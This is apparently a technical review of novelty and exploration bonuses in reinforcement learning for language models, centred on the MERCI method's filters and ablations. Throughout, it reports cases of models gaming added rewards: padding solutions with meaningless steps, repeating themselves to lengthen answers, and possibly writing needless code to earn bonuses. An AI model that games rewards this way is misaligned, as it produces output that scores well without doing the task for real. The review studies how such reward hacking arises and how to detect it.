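This is now known as the noisy-TV problem, after the example of a program that watches static. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) contrasts a program in front of a screen of white noise with one that always stays in the dark. Neither program can learn anything, because the dark is perfectly predictable and the noise is perfectly unpredictable. In text, repetition is like the dark and random characters are like the noise, so a reward for unpredictability discourages repetition but not random characters.

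In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a simulated maze of nine rooms, where a program had to find a distant goal, and gave the program an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some programs reached the goal consistently after long training. Even a perfect model of the television would not have eliminated the surprisal, because the expected surprisal of a random event equals its entropy. A fair coin gives an average surprisal of 0.69 per flip, no matter how many flips came before.

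Random network distillation was meant to avoid rewarding random noise, as Burda, Edwards and colleagues explained in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). The method predicts the output of a fixed network, which always gives the same output for the same picture, so the target isn't random. But every screen of static is still a new picture. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested the method with a program that carried a television and saw fresh white noise whenever it chose to watch. The paper reports that the method gave its highest bonuses for watching the noise.

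In another maze, *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found that a program trained with this bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in the television's room as one trained with a goal-directed method, even after finding the goal. The television lowered the first program's success rate by about 11% and the second's by 8%, so a lot of the time wasted in the room did little harm to the task. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes robust exploration around such distractions as an open problem.

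In text generation, the chosen token settles the next state, so all the randomness lies in the policy, as Yang and colleagues note. A surprisal bonus depends on how probable a token was before the software drew it, so the policy can earn the bonus through its own random choices. Burda and colleagues had warned in their maze study that a program that is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making progress.

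Random text can earn a large bonus. A policy that chose uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would average a surprisal of 11.5 nats per token, compared with 0.69 for a choice between two equally likely tokens. It could keep earning this bonus for as long as it stayed random. If it began to produce the same string repeatedly, that string would become probable and its surprisal would fall.

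A count-based bonus can reward a random string for being new even if it is useless, much as it would reward a fresh screen of static. The coin-flip method's better results in games with random moves offer little reassurance, because those moves lead to situations the game already contains rather than creating an endless supply of new ones.

Some defences that suit video games do not help with language models. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes a method that tries to ignore everything the program cannot affect. The method failed once the program had a remote control for the noisy television. A language model chooses every token it writes, so such a method would have nothing to ignore.

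The uncertainty Bellman equation doesn't solve the problem either. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) showed that earlier versions of the equation give only an upper bound on the variance, partly because they ignore the randomness in choosing actions. Suppose the policy is equally likely to choose any of 100 tokens, and the estimates of what follows each one are independent with a variance of 1. The variance of their average is 0.01, but the formula gives 1. So the formula overstates the variance most where the policy is most random.

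Zhang and colleagues limit their argument to self-contained tasks, in which the model has no contact with an unpredictable outside world. If a model could run code, it could print random numbers and read them, which would be much closer to the original television example.

A language model might never find these rewards, for two reasons. Random characters in the middle of a solution can disrupt the reasoning that follows, so they would often lower the outcome reward. A trained model also writes them very rarely, so reinforcement learning has few chances to reinforce them. A model is more likely to learn to earn the bonus with needless code, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote some before reinforcement learning and MERCI's network gave it high scores.

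## How strong is the evidence that models do this?

The evidence is indirect. In one experiment, a model trained with an exploration bonus but no content filter scored lower than a model trained with no bonus. This would make sense if the first model had learned to write junk to earn the bonus. But the researchers published no measurement of the junk, and there appears to be no published count of junk for any other exploration bonus. The evidence is better for other kinds of added reward, such as rewards for individual reasoning steps or for longer responses.

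### The MERCI experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-17K, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, for 120 GRPO steps. At 512 problems per step, that is about three and a half passes through the set. They tested the trained model on six mathematics benchmarks, then repeated the training with parts of MERCI removed or changed:

| Training | Average pass@k | Average mean@k |
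|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no bonus | 65.8 | 40.5 |
| Full MERCI | 67.4 | 42.2 |
| MERCI without the content filter | 63.8 | 38.9 |
| MERCI without the percentile and contiguity filters | 65.6 | 41.2 |
| MERCI with summed standard deviations | 66.2 | 41.9 |
| MERCI with the bonus added token by token | 63.2 | 39.3 |

The content filter withholds the bonus from text irrelevant to the task, such as Python code in these runs. The percentile and contiguity filters restrict the bonus to stretches of adjacent high-scoring tokens. The version with summed standard deviations takes the square root at each token before adding, instead of afterwards.

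Without the content filter, average mean@k was 1.6 points below plain GRPO, and it was lower on every benchmark:

| Benchmark | GRPO | Full MERCI | MERCI without the content filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 11.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 28.7 | 29.6 | 25.8 |
| Minerva | 41.8 | 44.1 | 40.6 |
| MATH500 | 79.0 | 80.7 | 77.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 40.3 | 42.6 | 37.9 |
| College Math | 42.0 | 42.9 | 41.9 |

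Average pass@k was 2.0 points below GRPO's printed average, or 1.4 points below the corrected average of 65.2. With the correction, the version without the percentile and contiguity filters scores slightly above GRPO instead of slightly below.

Chance affects pass@k more than mean@k, especially on the small AIME sets. Full MERCI's average pass@k was 3.6 points higher than that of the version without the content filter, but five AIME problems account for 2.8 of those points. Mean@k is steadier because it counts every attempt. Its standard error is at most about 0.6 points on each AIME set, with 256 attempts at each of 30 problems, and on MATH500, with 16 attempts at each of 500 problems. On these three benchmarks, the version without the content filter scored 1.4 to 2.9 points below GRPO in mean@k, which is more than chance in sampling the attempts can explain.

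Luck in training is harder to rule out. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error ranges, so each row of the first table seems to come from a single run. All six benchmarks test the same trained model, so one unlucky run could lower every score. The paper gives only a rough hint of how large such swings might be. Average mean@k changed by 0.5 points, about a third of the 1.6-point deficit, when GRPO training continued from step 120 to step 260, but two separate runs could differ by more than that.

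The complete method has more support. Zhang and colleagues also tested it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, replaces groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. MERCI raised DAPO's average pass@k from 66.9 to 69.0 and its average mean@k from 42.2 to 44.9.

In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write SQL database queries using problems from the Bird collection. When the model always chose its most likely token, adding MERCI to GRPO raised accuracy from 60.7% to 63.0% on Bird's test problems and from 74.7% to 78.0% on Spider, a separate benchmark. Adding it to DAPO raised accuracy by 0.9 points on Bird and 0.5 on Spider. MERCI did little to preserve the range of Spider problems the model could solve. Pass@16 fell from 94.6% before training to 82.9% with GRPO alone and to 85.6% with GRPO and MERCI.

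These results make it less likely that MERCI's advantage in mathematics was a fluke. Zhang and colleagues ran their ablations only on mathematics with GRPO, so the results are not evidence about junk text.

### What could have lowered the scores

If the model did exploit the bonus, it most likely did so by writing code, which MERCI's network already scored highly before reinforcement learning. The extra code would lower accuracy by interrupting the reasoning and using up part of the 3,072-token limit.

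This is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues give no evidence that the amount of code increased. They don't count junk of any kind or show any responses from the unfiltered versions. They plot response length during training only for the main comparison between MERCI and ordinary training, not for the ablations.

Zhang and colleagues explain the low scores differently. They write that training can become unstable without the content filter, and that a dense bonus makes the updates noisier. This noise can do harm even if the model never learns to pursue the bonus.

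In the earlier group of eight, each wrong response has an advantage of −0.58. Suppose one of them contains code and has a standardized bonus of +1. MERCI multiplies this bonus by a coefficient of at most 0.4, which could raise the advantage as high as −0.18, but a cap stops it at −0.29, half the original penalty. The update then discourages this response half as strongly as the other wrong ones. Over thousands of groups, that could teach the model to write code. But the update also penalizes the response's faulty reasoning half as much, which could lower accuracy even if the amount of code never changed.

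This possibility is worth taking seriously because the version with the bonus added token by token scored about as badly as the version without the content filter. Zhang and colleagues describe no change to the token-by-token version's filters. If its content filter was active, a bonus can make a model score lower than GRPO even when code earns no bonus.

A bonus can interfere with training in ways other than rewarding junk text, so a lower score alone is poor evidence that a model is producing junk. *ExTra* warns that adding a novelty reward before GRPO standardizes the rewards can shrink or distort the contribution of the correct answer. MERCI avoids this by adding its bonus after standardization.

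The ablation therefore gives fairly good evidence that the content filter helped in this experiment, although the doubt about single runs remains. It gives much weaker evidence that the filter helped by stopping the model from producing junk text to earn the bonus.

### Junk without an exploration bonus

Even a count of junk in the unfiltered responses would not be enough, because language models also write junk when nobody rewards novelty. In the MERCI paper, Zhang and colleagues print two solutions to an AIME problem about logarithms, one from a model trained with DAPO alone and one from a model trained with DAPO and MERCI. Both reach the correct answer, 33. The model trained without the bonus then adds a block of Python to confirm the result, along with the program's supposed output, while the model trained with MERCI adds no code. One pair of solutions can't establish a pattern, but the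 needless code in this pair did not come from an exploration bonus.

Rare characters can also appear without an exploration bonus. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a close relative of the model used for MERCI. The model solved 83.3% of problems on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, when it always chose the most likely token, but only 52.8% when it sampled tokens at a temperature of 1. They attribute the lower score to the model's tendency to produce strange characters when sampling. After further reinforcement learning without any reward for novelty, sampled accuracy rose to 81.2%. MERCI's training also sampled at a temperature of 1, so some strange characters might have appeared even without a bonus.

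*LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) describes a smaller check, in which reviewers manually examined 50 texts that the base model SmolLM2-1.7B generated without a prompt and removed eight (16%) as incoherent. The paper also notes that its novelty measure does not easily distinguish a new combination of ideas from noise.

Training can make junk more common even when the added reward has nothing to do with novelty. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories. In one version, a judge model scored each story against a fixed list of criteria. The trained model repeated phrases more than the original, with a repetition score of 13.58 against 11.51. Some of its stories also contained stray non-English tokens, such as a string of underscores and symbols mid-sentence. The paper doesn't report how many stories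 were affected.

The entropy of this model's output fell steadily during training, so the stray tokens appeared as its writing became less varied. Someone who saw only the stories might easily have blamed these tokens on an exploration bonus. In the main method, where the judge compared stories in pairs and the researchers introduced the criteria one at a time, the repetition score fell to 7.52, well below the original model's. Reinforcement learning can therefore increase or reduce junk, depending on the reward.

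Motwani and colleagues also added an exploration bonus to their main method, rewarding stories whose hidden states differed from those of other stories for the same prompt. With the bonus, the trained model's win rate against the original fell from 73.9% to 60.0% on FictionBench, where a judge model chooses between two stories. On a second writing benchmark it fell from 69.3% to 48.9%, while the score on a third rose from 80.9 to 82.2. The paper gives no repetition score for this version, so we can't directly compare repetition with and without the bonus.

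### Rewards for steps and for length

The best-documented case of junk in mathematical reasoning involves a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on a reward for the correct answer plus the sum of the grades for all the steps. They measured accuracy on MATH with the model always choosing its most likely token:

| Training | Accuracy, % |
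|---|---|
| None | 24.9 |
| Reward for correct answers | 30.6 |
| With step grades added, after one pass through the data | 11.2 |
| With step grades reworked so that extra steps no longer pay | 31.4 |

The model trained with the original step grades was less than half as accurate as before training. As in MERCI, an added reward lowered accuracy and a remedy undid the harm. But Gao and colleagues also examined the responses. Solution length and the number of steps rose sharply during training, and many of the steps were meaningless.

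In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. Its first steps, such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", contained no mathematics but earned grades above 0.9. Later steps were just a single emoji or word and still earned between 0.12 and 0.20. The response earned a total reward of 146.42. A correct answer was worth 5 and a step at most 1, so the response must have contained more than 140 steps.

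Gao and colleagues also tested the reward without training a model on it. They took correct solutions and added nonsense steps at the end or repeated a step in the middle. The altered solutions received much higher summed grades than the originals. This confirmed that junk raised the reward, and the growth in meaningless steps showed that the model had learned to write it. No equivalent pair of results exists for MERCI.

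The comparison with exploration bonuses has limits. Nearly every step received a positive grade, the grades were summed, and the grading model stayed fixed during training. MERCI, by contrast, divides by length and keeps training its novelty estimator, so padding should increase the reward much less.

Exploitation may take longer to appear under a better-designed reward. When Gao and colleagues standardized the step grades, accuracy was still 29.7% after two passes through the data but fell to 12.4% after five. They describe this as instability and do not say how much of it junk text caused. MERCI's training ended after about three and a half passes, so a slow increase in junk might have had little time to show.

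Rewarding length has led to repetition. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes training a Llama-3.1-8B model with a reward that penalized long wrong answers less than short wrong ones. This was meant to encourage the model to think longer about problems it could not yet solve. With enough training, the model instead lengthened its responses to hard questions by repeating itself.

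The researchers then compared runs with and without a penalty for repeated phrases. The penalty led to shorter responses and better results. They also found that repetition was worse when the model got few answers right, because the reward then favoured long responses more strongly. An exploration bonus that softens the penalty on wrong answers might have a similar effect, so hard problems would be a sensible place to look for junk.

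*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that models exploit rewards meant to encourage longer responses. But response length alone is an unreliable measure of junk, because exploitation doesn't always make responses longer. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), some models trained on mathematics add many correct but unnecessary steps to get a higher score from a reward model, while others write extremely few steps.

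These cases show that language models can find and exploit flaws in an added reward, even when they also earn a reward for correct answers. This makes it more plausible that models exploit exploration bonuses. However, the cases do not show that MERCI's bonus was flawed enough, or large enough, for a model to exploit it within 120 steps.

### A comparison that would isolate the bonus

A suitable experiment would train four versions of the same model on the same problems, each several times with different random seeds. One version would use GRPO alone, one MERCI without the content filter, and one full MERCI. The fourth would also use MERCI without the content filter, but with the bonuses shuffled among the eight responses to each problem before they are added to the advantages. Shuffling preserves the size of the bonuses and the noise they add but removes the connection between the bonus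 and the text, so the model is no longer rewarded for writing junk.

The possible explanations for MERCI's low scores without the content filter predict different results:

| Explanation | Junk with the unfiltered bonus | Accuracy with the shuffled bonus |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned to write junk for the bonus | Rises above the level under GRPO | Higher than with the unfiltered bonus |
| The bonus made training noisier | Stays near the level under GRPO | About as low as with the unfiltered bonus |
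| The original run was unlucky | Stays near the level under GRPO | Close to GRPO, as is accuracy with the unfiltered bonus |

More than one explanation could be true. For example, if the amount of junk rose and accuracy also fell with the shuffled bonus, both exploitation and noise would be involved.

Researchers would need to measure junk before training and at regular intervals during it. A program can count code blocks, repeated phrases and unusual characters, and record how many responses reach the length limit. They should keep separate counts for correct and incorrect responses, because a correct response that contains junk earns the outcome reward as well as the bonus.

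A judge model could look for less obvious cases. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a judge that checks for jumbled words, random symbols, endless repetition and answers that ignore the task. These checks would probably not catch a tidy but needless block of code. The researchers could test such a block by deleting it and having the model finish the solution from the remaining text. If accuracy does not change, the code was probably useless.

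Reading a few dozen responses would not be enough to detect a modest change. The review of SmolLM2's output found eight incoherent texts out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%. Detecting an increase from 10% to 15% would take about 700 responses per version, before allowing for differences between training runs. A program could easily check that many. Testing one version on MATH500 with 16 attempts per problem produces 8,000 responses, so if Zhang and colleagues kept the outputs from their ablations, they could count the code blocks without training new models.

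Researchers could also repeat Gao and colleagues' test on altered solutions, inserting code, repeated sentences or random characters into finished solutions and recording how the bonus changes. If they saved the novelty estimator at several points in training, they could see whether each kind of junk stops earning a bonus as it becomes familiar.

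## What do the percentile and contiguity filters remove?

MERCI's percentile filter keeps the highest token scores in each response, and its contiguity filter then keeps only those that occur in runs. Neither filter depends on what the text means. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a budget for exploration. They argue that a bonus at nearly every token would encourage aimless exploration and make training updates noisier.

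### The percentile filter

The percentile filter ranks the tokens in a response by score and keeps the top 30% in mathematics and the top 20% in SQL. In a 1,000-token mathematics solution, it keeps 300 tokens and counts the other 700 as zero.

Zhang and colleagues keep the top 30% of tokens in each response, instead of every token above a fixed score, because scores fall as the coin flipping network trains on more of the model's text. A percentage cutoff still keeps tokens when all the scores are low. If developers used a fixed threshold of 0.5 and the typical high score later fell from 0.6 to 0.06, no tokens would pass until they lowered the threshold by hand.

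The filter also stops routine text from affecting the bonus. Take the earlier 100-token solution, in which half the tokens score 0.1 and half score 0.3, and apply only the percentile filter:

| Response | Bonus, no filter | Bonus, top 30% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Solution alone | 0.447 | 0.300 |
| With 20 filler tokens at 0.05 | 0.418 | 0.300 |
| Without its 50 most routine tokens | 0.548 | 0.300 |
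| With 20 junk tokens at 1.0 | 0.577 | 0.455 |

With the filter, leaving out routine steps no longer raises the bonus. But adding high-scoring junk raises it by 52%, compared with 29% without the filter, because the filter removes ordinary text from the total and leaves the junk in.

In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a similar filter on entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same model as in MERCI's mathematics runs, with an extra objective term that favoured high entropy. When they applied this term strongly at every token, the model's probabilities spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary by step 40, and it wrote mostly meaningless text.

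Their method, SIREN, therefore counts entropy only at the highest-entropy tokens in each response. It also ignores unlikely choices when calculating the entropy at each token, and it steers entropy towards its initial level instead of pushing it as high as possible. Jiang and colleagues removed these parts in turn and measured the average accuracy of single answers and of majority votes on five mathematics benchmarks:

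| Version | Majority vote | Single answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full SIREN | 54.6 | 46.1 |
| Without the percentile filter | 48.9 | 44.0 |
| Counting unlikely choices | 49.2 | 43.1 |
| With neither restriction | 52.3 | 43.6 |
| Without the target level | 44.3 | 30.6 |

The percentile filter raised the majority-vote score from 48.9 to 54.6 when SIREN also ignored unlikely choices, but lowered it from 52.3 to 49.2 when SIREN counted them. There is no sign that the filter helped without the other restriction.

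The last row is more worrying for anyone relying on a percentile filter, because that version had both restrictions and its entropy still rose far too high, even when Jiang and colleagues made the extra term very weak. Since limiting the term to a few tokens did not prevent this, the cap on MERCI's bonus may matter more than the share of tokens that earn it.

### The contiguity filter

The contiguity filter keeps a token only if it belongs to a run of adjacent tokens that all passed the percentile filter. An isolated token gets no bonus, even if its score is the highest in the response. An illustration in the MERCI paper uses runs of three.

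Zhang and colleagues say that discarding isolated spikes makes the updates steadier. But MERCI combines the token scores into one number per response, rather than using each score only for its own token's update, so a single spike has little effect. In a 1,000-token response with an average score of 0.2, raising one token's score from 0.2 to 1 increases the unfiltered bonus only from 0.447 to 0.448. Discarding spikes makes a noticeable difference only when a response has many of them.

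A better reason for the contiguity filter is that a single high score is weak evidence of an interesting step. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of finding the important decision points in a model's reasoning. Entropy at single tokens often picked out punctuation and other superficial features. Averaging entropy over consecutive tokens worked better, and windows of four to eight tokens worked best. Windows of 16 to 32 included too many low-entropy tokens.

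Chen and colleagues' result supports looking at neighbouring tokens, but not MERCI's exact rule, which requires every token in a run to score highly. If one token has an entropy of 3 and the next three have zero, the average over the four is 0.75, which might still be high enough to count. MERCI's rule would discard this spike. Another difference is that Chen and colleagues measured entropy, which can behave differently from a pseudo-count.

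Other work on entropy gives similar reasons to distrust single tokens. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that entropy can be high where the model is only choosing between near-synonyms, such as "company" and "company's". *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared the top 30% of tokens by entropy with the tokens used to plan the solution. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the rest reflected only variations in wording.

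The contiguity filter is stricter when the percentile filter keeps fewer tokens. If high scores occurred at random positions and the percentile filter kept half the tokens, about 50% of those kept would belong to runs of three or more. That share would fall to 22% at MERCI's setting for mathematics, which keeps 30% of tokens, and to 10% at its setting for SQL, which keeps 20%. The same minimum run length therefore removes a larger share of randomly placed high scores in SQL than in mathematics.

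### A worked example

Suppose ten tokens have these scores:

0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.75, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1

The scores add up to 4.35. Without filters, the bonus is √(4.35/10), or 0.660.

With the settings from the paper's illustration, the percentile filter keeps the top half of the tokens and the contiguity filter requires runs of three. Tokens 1, 4, 5, 6 and 8 pass the percentile filter. The contiguity filter then discards tokens 1 and 8 because none of their neighbours passed, even though token 1 has the highest score. Tokens 4 to 6 remain, with a total score of 2.25, so the bonus is √(2.25/10), or 0.474.

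Next, add junk tokens with a score of 1.0 each, assuming that the other scores don't change:

| Response | Tokens | Bonus, no filters | Bonus, both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.660 | 0.474 |
| With one junk token at the end | 11 | 0.697 | 0.452 |
| With five junk tokens, scattered among the low scores | 15 | 0.790 | 0 |
| With five junk tokens in a row at the end | 15 | 0.790 | 0.577 |

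A single junk token raises the unfiltered bonus but lowers the filtered one, because it lengthens the response without earning any filtered bonus itself. Five scattered junk tokens reduce the filtered bonus to zero. Of the fifteen tokens, the percentile filter keeps the five junk tokens and tokens 1 and 5. The contiguity filter then removes all seven because no three are consecutive.

When the five junk tokens are in a row, the same seven tokens pass the percentile filter, but the junk now forms the only run that counts, and the bonus is √(5/15), or 0.577. Junk has raised the filtered bonus by 22%, about the same as the 20% rise without filters. The original run at tokens 4 to 6 no longer counts, because tokens 4 and 6 don't pass the percentile filter and token 5 has no neighbours that do.

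The filters work well against scattered junk but do almost nothing against a continuous passage of it. This is a serious gap because needless code, repeated sentences and strings of rare characters all tend to be continuous. In a real mathematics response, a 300-token block of code after a 700-token solution could fill the whole 30% allowance if its tokens had the highest scores. The bonus would then be the same whether the solution was original or routine.

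These figures follow MERCI's formula, which divides by the length of the response, but Zhang and colleagues describe an average over the retained tokens. With that average, the filtered bonus would be 0.866 for the original response and 1 with the run of junk, so the junk would still raise the bonus.

### Decisive single tokens

The contiguity filter can discard a token that changes the direction of a solution. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they often lead to different lines of reasoning. Many are short words. Jiang and colleagues give "To", "Once" and "Then" as examples, and *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) found that uncertainty spiked most often on words such as "so", "but", "if" and "maybe". The text after such a word may be easy to predict, so the word's high score would be isolated.

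This problem should be less severe for MERCI than for a method based on entropy or surprisal. Once the model has written "Alternatively, use", the next few words may be predictable, but the coin flipping network scores the whole text so far. If the new approach is unfamiliar, the text that follows should also score highly and form a run. The word that introduced the approach then receives the bonus too, because MERCI applies one bonus to every token in the response.

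Researchers also disagree about how much these single words matter. Chen and colleagues note that "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even when they mark an important change of direction. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviewed studies of high-entropy tokens and found no consensus on whether the tokens mark real choices or just uncertainty.

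### Dull responses and untested settings

Another drawback of keeping a fixed share of tokens is that some always pass, however dull the response. If all eight responses to a problem are dull, standardizing still rewards the least dull of them, because the calculation sets no minimum for novelty.

*ARES* suggests a way around this. It finds the 95th percentile of entropy in each response and uses the average over a batch as the cutoff for every response. If a batch contained a dull response with a 95th percentile of 0.4 and a more varied one with 1.6, the shared cutoff would be 1.0. More than 5% of the tokens in the varied response would pass, but few or none in the dull one. The cutoff would still fall as scores fell during training. Chen and colleagues use it to decide where the model should try several continuations, and nobody seems to have tested it as a filter on a novelty bonus.

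A fixed share may also suit some problems better than others. Chen and colleagues found that correct answers to easy problems contained fewer high-entropy tokens than incorrect ones, while correct answers to hard problems contained more. If novelty follows the same pattern, a share large enough for hard problems would encourage needless exploration on easy ones.

The right filter settings are hard to guess. In the ten-token example, keeping the top 30% of tokens instead of the top half would leave only tokens 1, 5 and 6. These include no run of three, so the bonus would fall from 0.474 to zero. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison of different percentages and do not list the minimum run length among their settings. They removed both filters together in their ablation, so we cannot tell how much each contributed to the modest benefit they found.

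### Scoring only the most surprising tokens

A different way to concentrate the bonus is to score a fixed number of tokens. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues measured the surprisal of each token under a frozen reference model and averaged only the 100 highest values:

s = (1/100) × (the sum of the 100 highest surprisals in the response)

Their responses were about 25,000 tokens long, so the score depended on roughly 0.4% of the text. They standardized the score among the correct responses to the same problem, limited it to between −2 and +2, and multiplied it by 0.1, so the bonus could change the reward by at most 0.2.

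They chose this rule because the average surprisal of a whole response barely differed from one response to another. For 100 puzzles and 100 mathematics problems, with 32 responses to each puzzle, they calculated how much several scores varied among responses to the same problem:

| Score | Standard deviation, puzzles | Standard deviation, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.024 | 0.024 |
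| Average of the top 10 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Average of the top 100 | 0.276 | 0.260 |
| Average of the top 200 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Maniparambil and colleagues describe the increase as 10- to 15-fold, though these figures give about 11-fold. They attribute the small variation in the plain average to formatting and connecting words, which are likely in any response. They chose 100 tokens partly because 200 produced no further increase.

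They also argue that the plain average would produce a bonus of about 0.005, too small to matter, compared with 0.05 for the top 100. This doesn't follow from their formula, because standardizing removes the difference in spread, as it does for MERCI's bonuses. If there are only two correct responses, for example, the more surprising one gets the same bonus under either rule. The choice of rule matters only if it changes which responses rank as novel, or how much they stand out from the rest of the group.

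A wider spread does not prove that the top-100 score is more informative, because averages of fewer numbers vary more by chance. If surprisals were independent, an average of 100 randomly chosen tokens would vary about 16 times as much as an average of all 25,000. The top 100 are not a random sample, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it is large enough that the 11-fold increase in spread could be mostly noise.

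Predictable tokens also do not necessarily hide the interesting ones in a plain average. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to a response's total entropy. If surprisal behaves similarly, predictable tokens lower the average but do little to change which responses rank highest, so the plain average may still be useful. In *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026) base their adjustment on surprisal divided by response length. They compare responses to the same problem and limit the size of the adjustment, and they report that their method increased the range of problems the model could solve.

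The top-100 rule could let a short burst of junk earn a much larger bonus. Suppose the average surprisal of a 25,000-token mathematics response is 0.3, and the lowest values among its top 100 are about 3. The model then adds eight junk tokens with a surprisal of 10 each. Each replaces a value of about 3, so the top-100 score rises by 8 × 7 / 100 = 0.56, which is more than two standard deviations. The plain average rises by only about 0.003, or 0.13 standard deviations, and raising it by two standard deviations would take about 125 such tokens.

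Eight rare tokens scattered through the response would raise the score as much as eight in a row, but MERCI's contiguity filter would discard the scattered ones. Eight odd tokens are also unlikely to spoil the answer to a 25,000-token solution, so limiting the bonus to correct responses would do little to discourage them. Once 100 junk tokens fill the list, more junk of the same kind doesn't raise the score. The top-100 rule therefore creates little incentive for long blocks of junk, and MERCI's first two filters remove most of the incentive for anything shorter.

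Keeping a fixed number of tokens also favours longer responses. If a response doubles in length and its second half is as surprising as its first, the top 100 tokens will be roughly the top 50 from each half, and their average will be higher than that of the top 100 from either half alone. Keeping a percentage avoids this because the number of tokens kept grows with the response. Maniparambil and colleagues chose 100 in pilot runs that limited responses to 12,000 tokens, less than half the 28,000-token limit in their main experiment, so the rule was more selective in the main experiment.

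## How does a content filter decide what is junk?

MERCI's percentile and contiguity filters can let a long block of Python through, so its third filter, the content filter, has to remove the block's bonus. Zhang and colleagues explain how they handle code only for their mathematics runs, where they exclude any Python from the bonus because nothing in those runs could execute it.

The paper gives no rule for deciding how many repeats are too many or which characters count as rare, and neither does the front page of Zhang and colleagues' code repository. A footnote says that the filter is optional and that developers can configure it for each task. A rule against all code would make no sense in the SQL experiments, where the answer is code. The paper doesn't say what, if anything, the filter removed there.

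Even when the junk is Python code, a developer has to decide where it begins and ends. In the earlier logarithm problem, the model writes an introduction to the Python check before the program and repeats the answer in words after the output. If the filter removes only the program, the made-up output can still earn a bonus, because MERCI's network also gave output high scores.

### Withholding a bonus or imposing a penalty

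Losing a bonus is milder than paying a penalty. Take the earlier group of eight responses, in which two were correct, and suppose that one of those two contains a needless block of code. Its advantage depends on how the developer treats the code:

| Rule | Correct, no code | Correct, with code |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| MERCI, if the response with code gets no bonus | up to +2.60 | +1.73 |
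| GRPO with 0.5 taken off the reward for code | +2.33 | +0.90 |
| GRPO with a reward only for correct answers without code | +2.65 | −0.38 |

Training with MERCI still reinforces the code, though it may reinforce a novel solution without code more. A penalty of 0.5 roughly halves the reinforcement. The last rule treats the response as a wrong answer and discourages all of it, including the correct reasoning.

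The order of MERCI's filters makes the third one harsher than it looks, because code competes for a place in the top 30% before the content filter removes it. Suppose a response has 700 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token block of code. Each code token scores 0.8, while the best 30% of the reasoning tokens average 0.4 and all occur in runs:

| Response and treatment | Tokens that count | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
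| Reasoning alone | 210 of reasoning | 0.346 |
| With code, no content filter | 300 of code | 0.490 |
| With code, removed after the other filters | none | 0 |
| With code, removed before the other filters | 210 of reasoning | 0.290 |

Because the published method ranks the tokens before removing the code, the code uses up the whole allowance and then loses its bonus. The response then earns nothing for its reasoning, however original. Developers could avoid this by removing the code before ranking the tokens. The bonus would still be lower than for the reasoning alone, because the formula divides by the full length of the response, including the code.

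### Does code help when nothing runs it?

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that code is far from irrelevant for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model in MERCI's mathematics experiments. They looked for the string "python" in several models' answers to the MATH-500 problems. They then forced each model to begin its answer with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." No model could run the code it wrote. All figures are percentages:

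| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Overall accuracy | Overall accuracy, forced to start with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | | | 36.8 | 15.2 |

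(The paper also prints 35.0 for the first model's accuracy without code, but only 28.0 fits the overall figure.)

The two specialized mathematics models were much more accurate when they used code. Forcing the larger one to start with Python raised its overall accuracy by 15 points, so the difference probably wasn't just a result of using code on easier problems. Shao and colleagues also trained models with a reward for any answer that contained "python", right or wrong. After 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in more than 99% of its answers, and its accuracy rose at least as much as with the forced opening.

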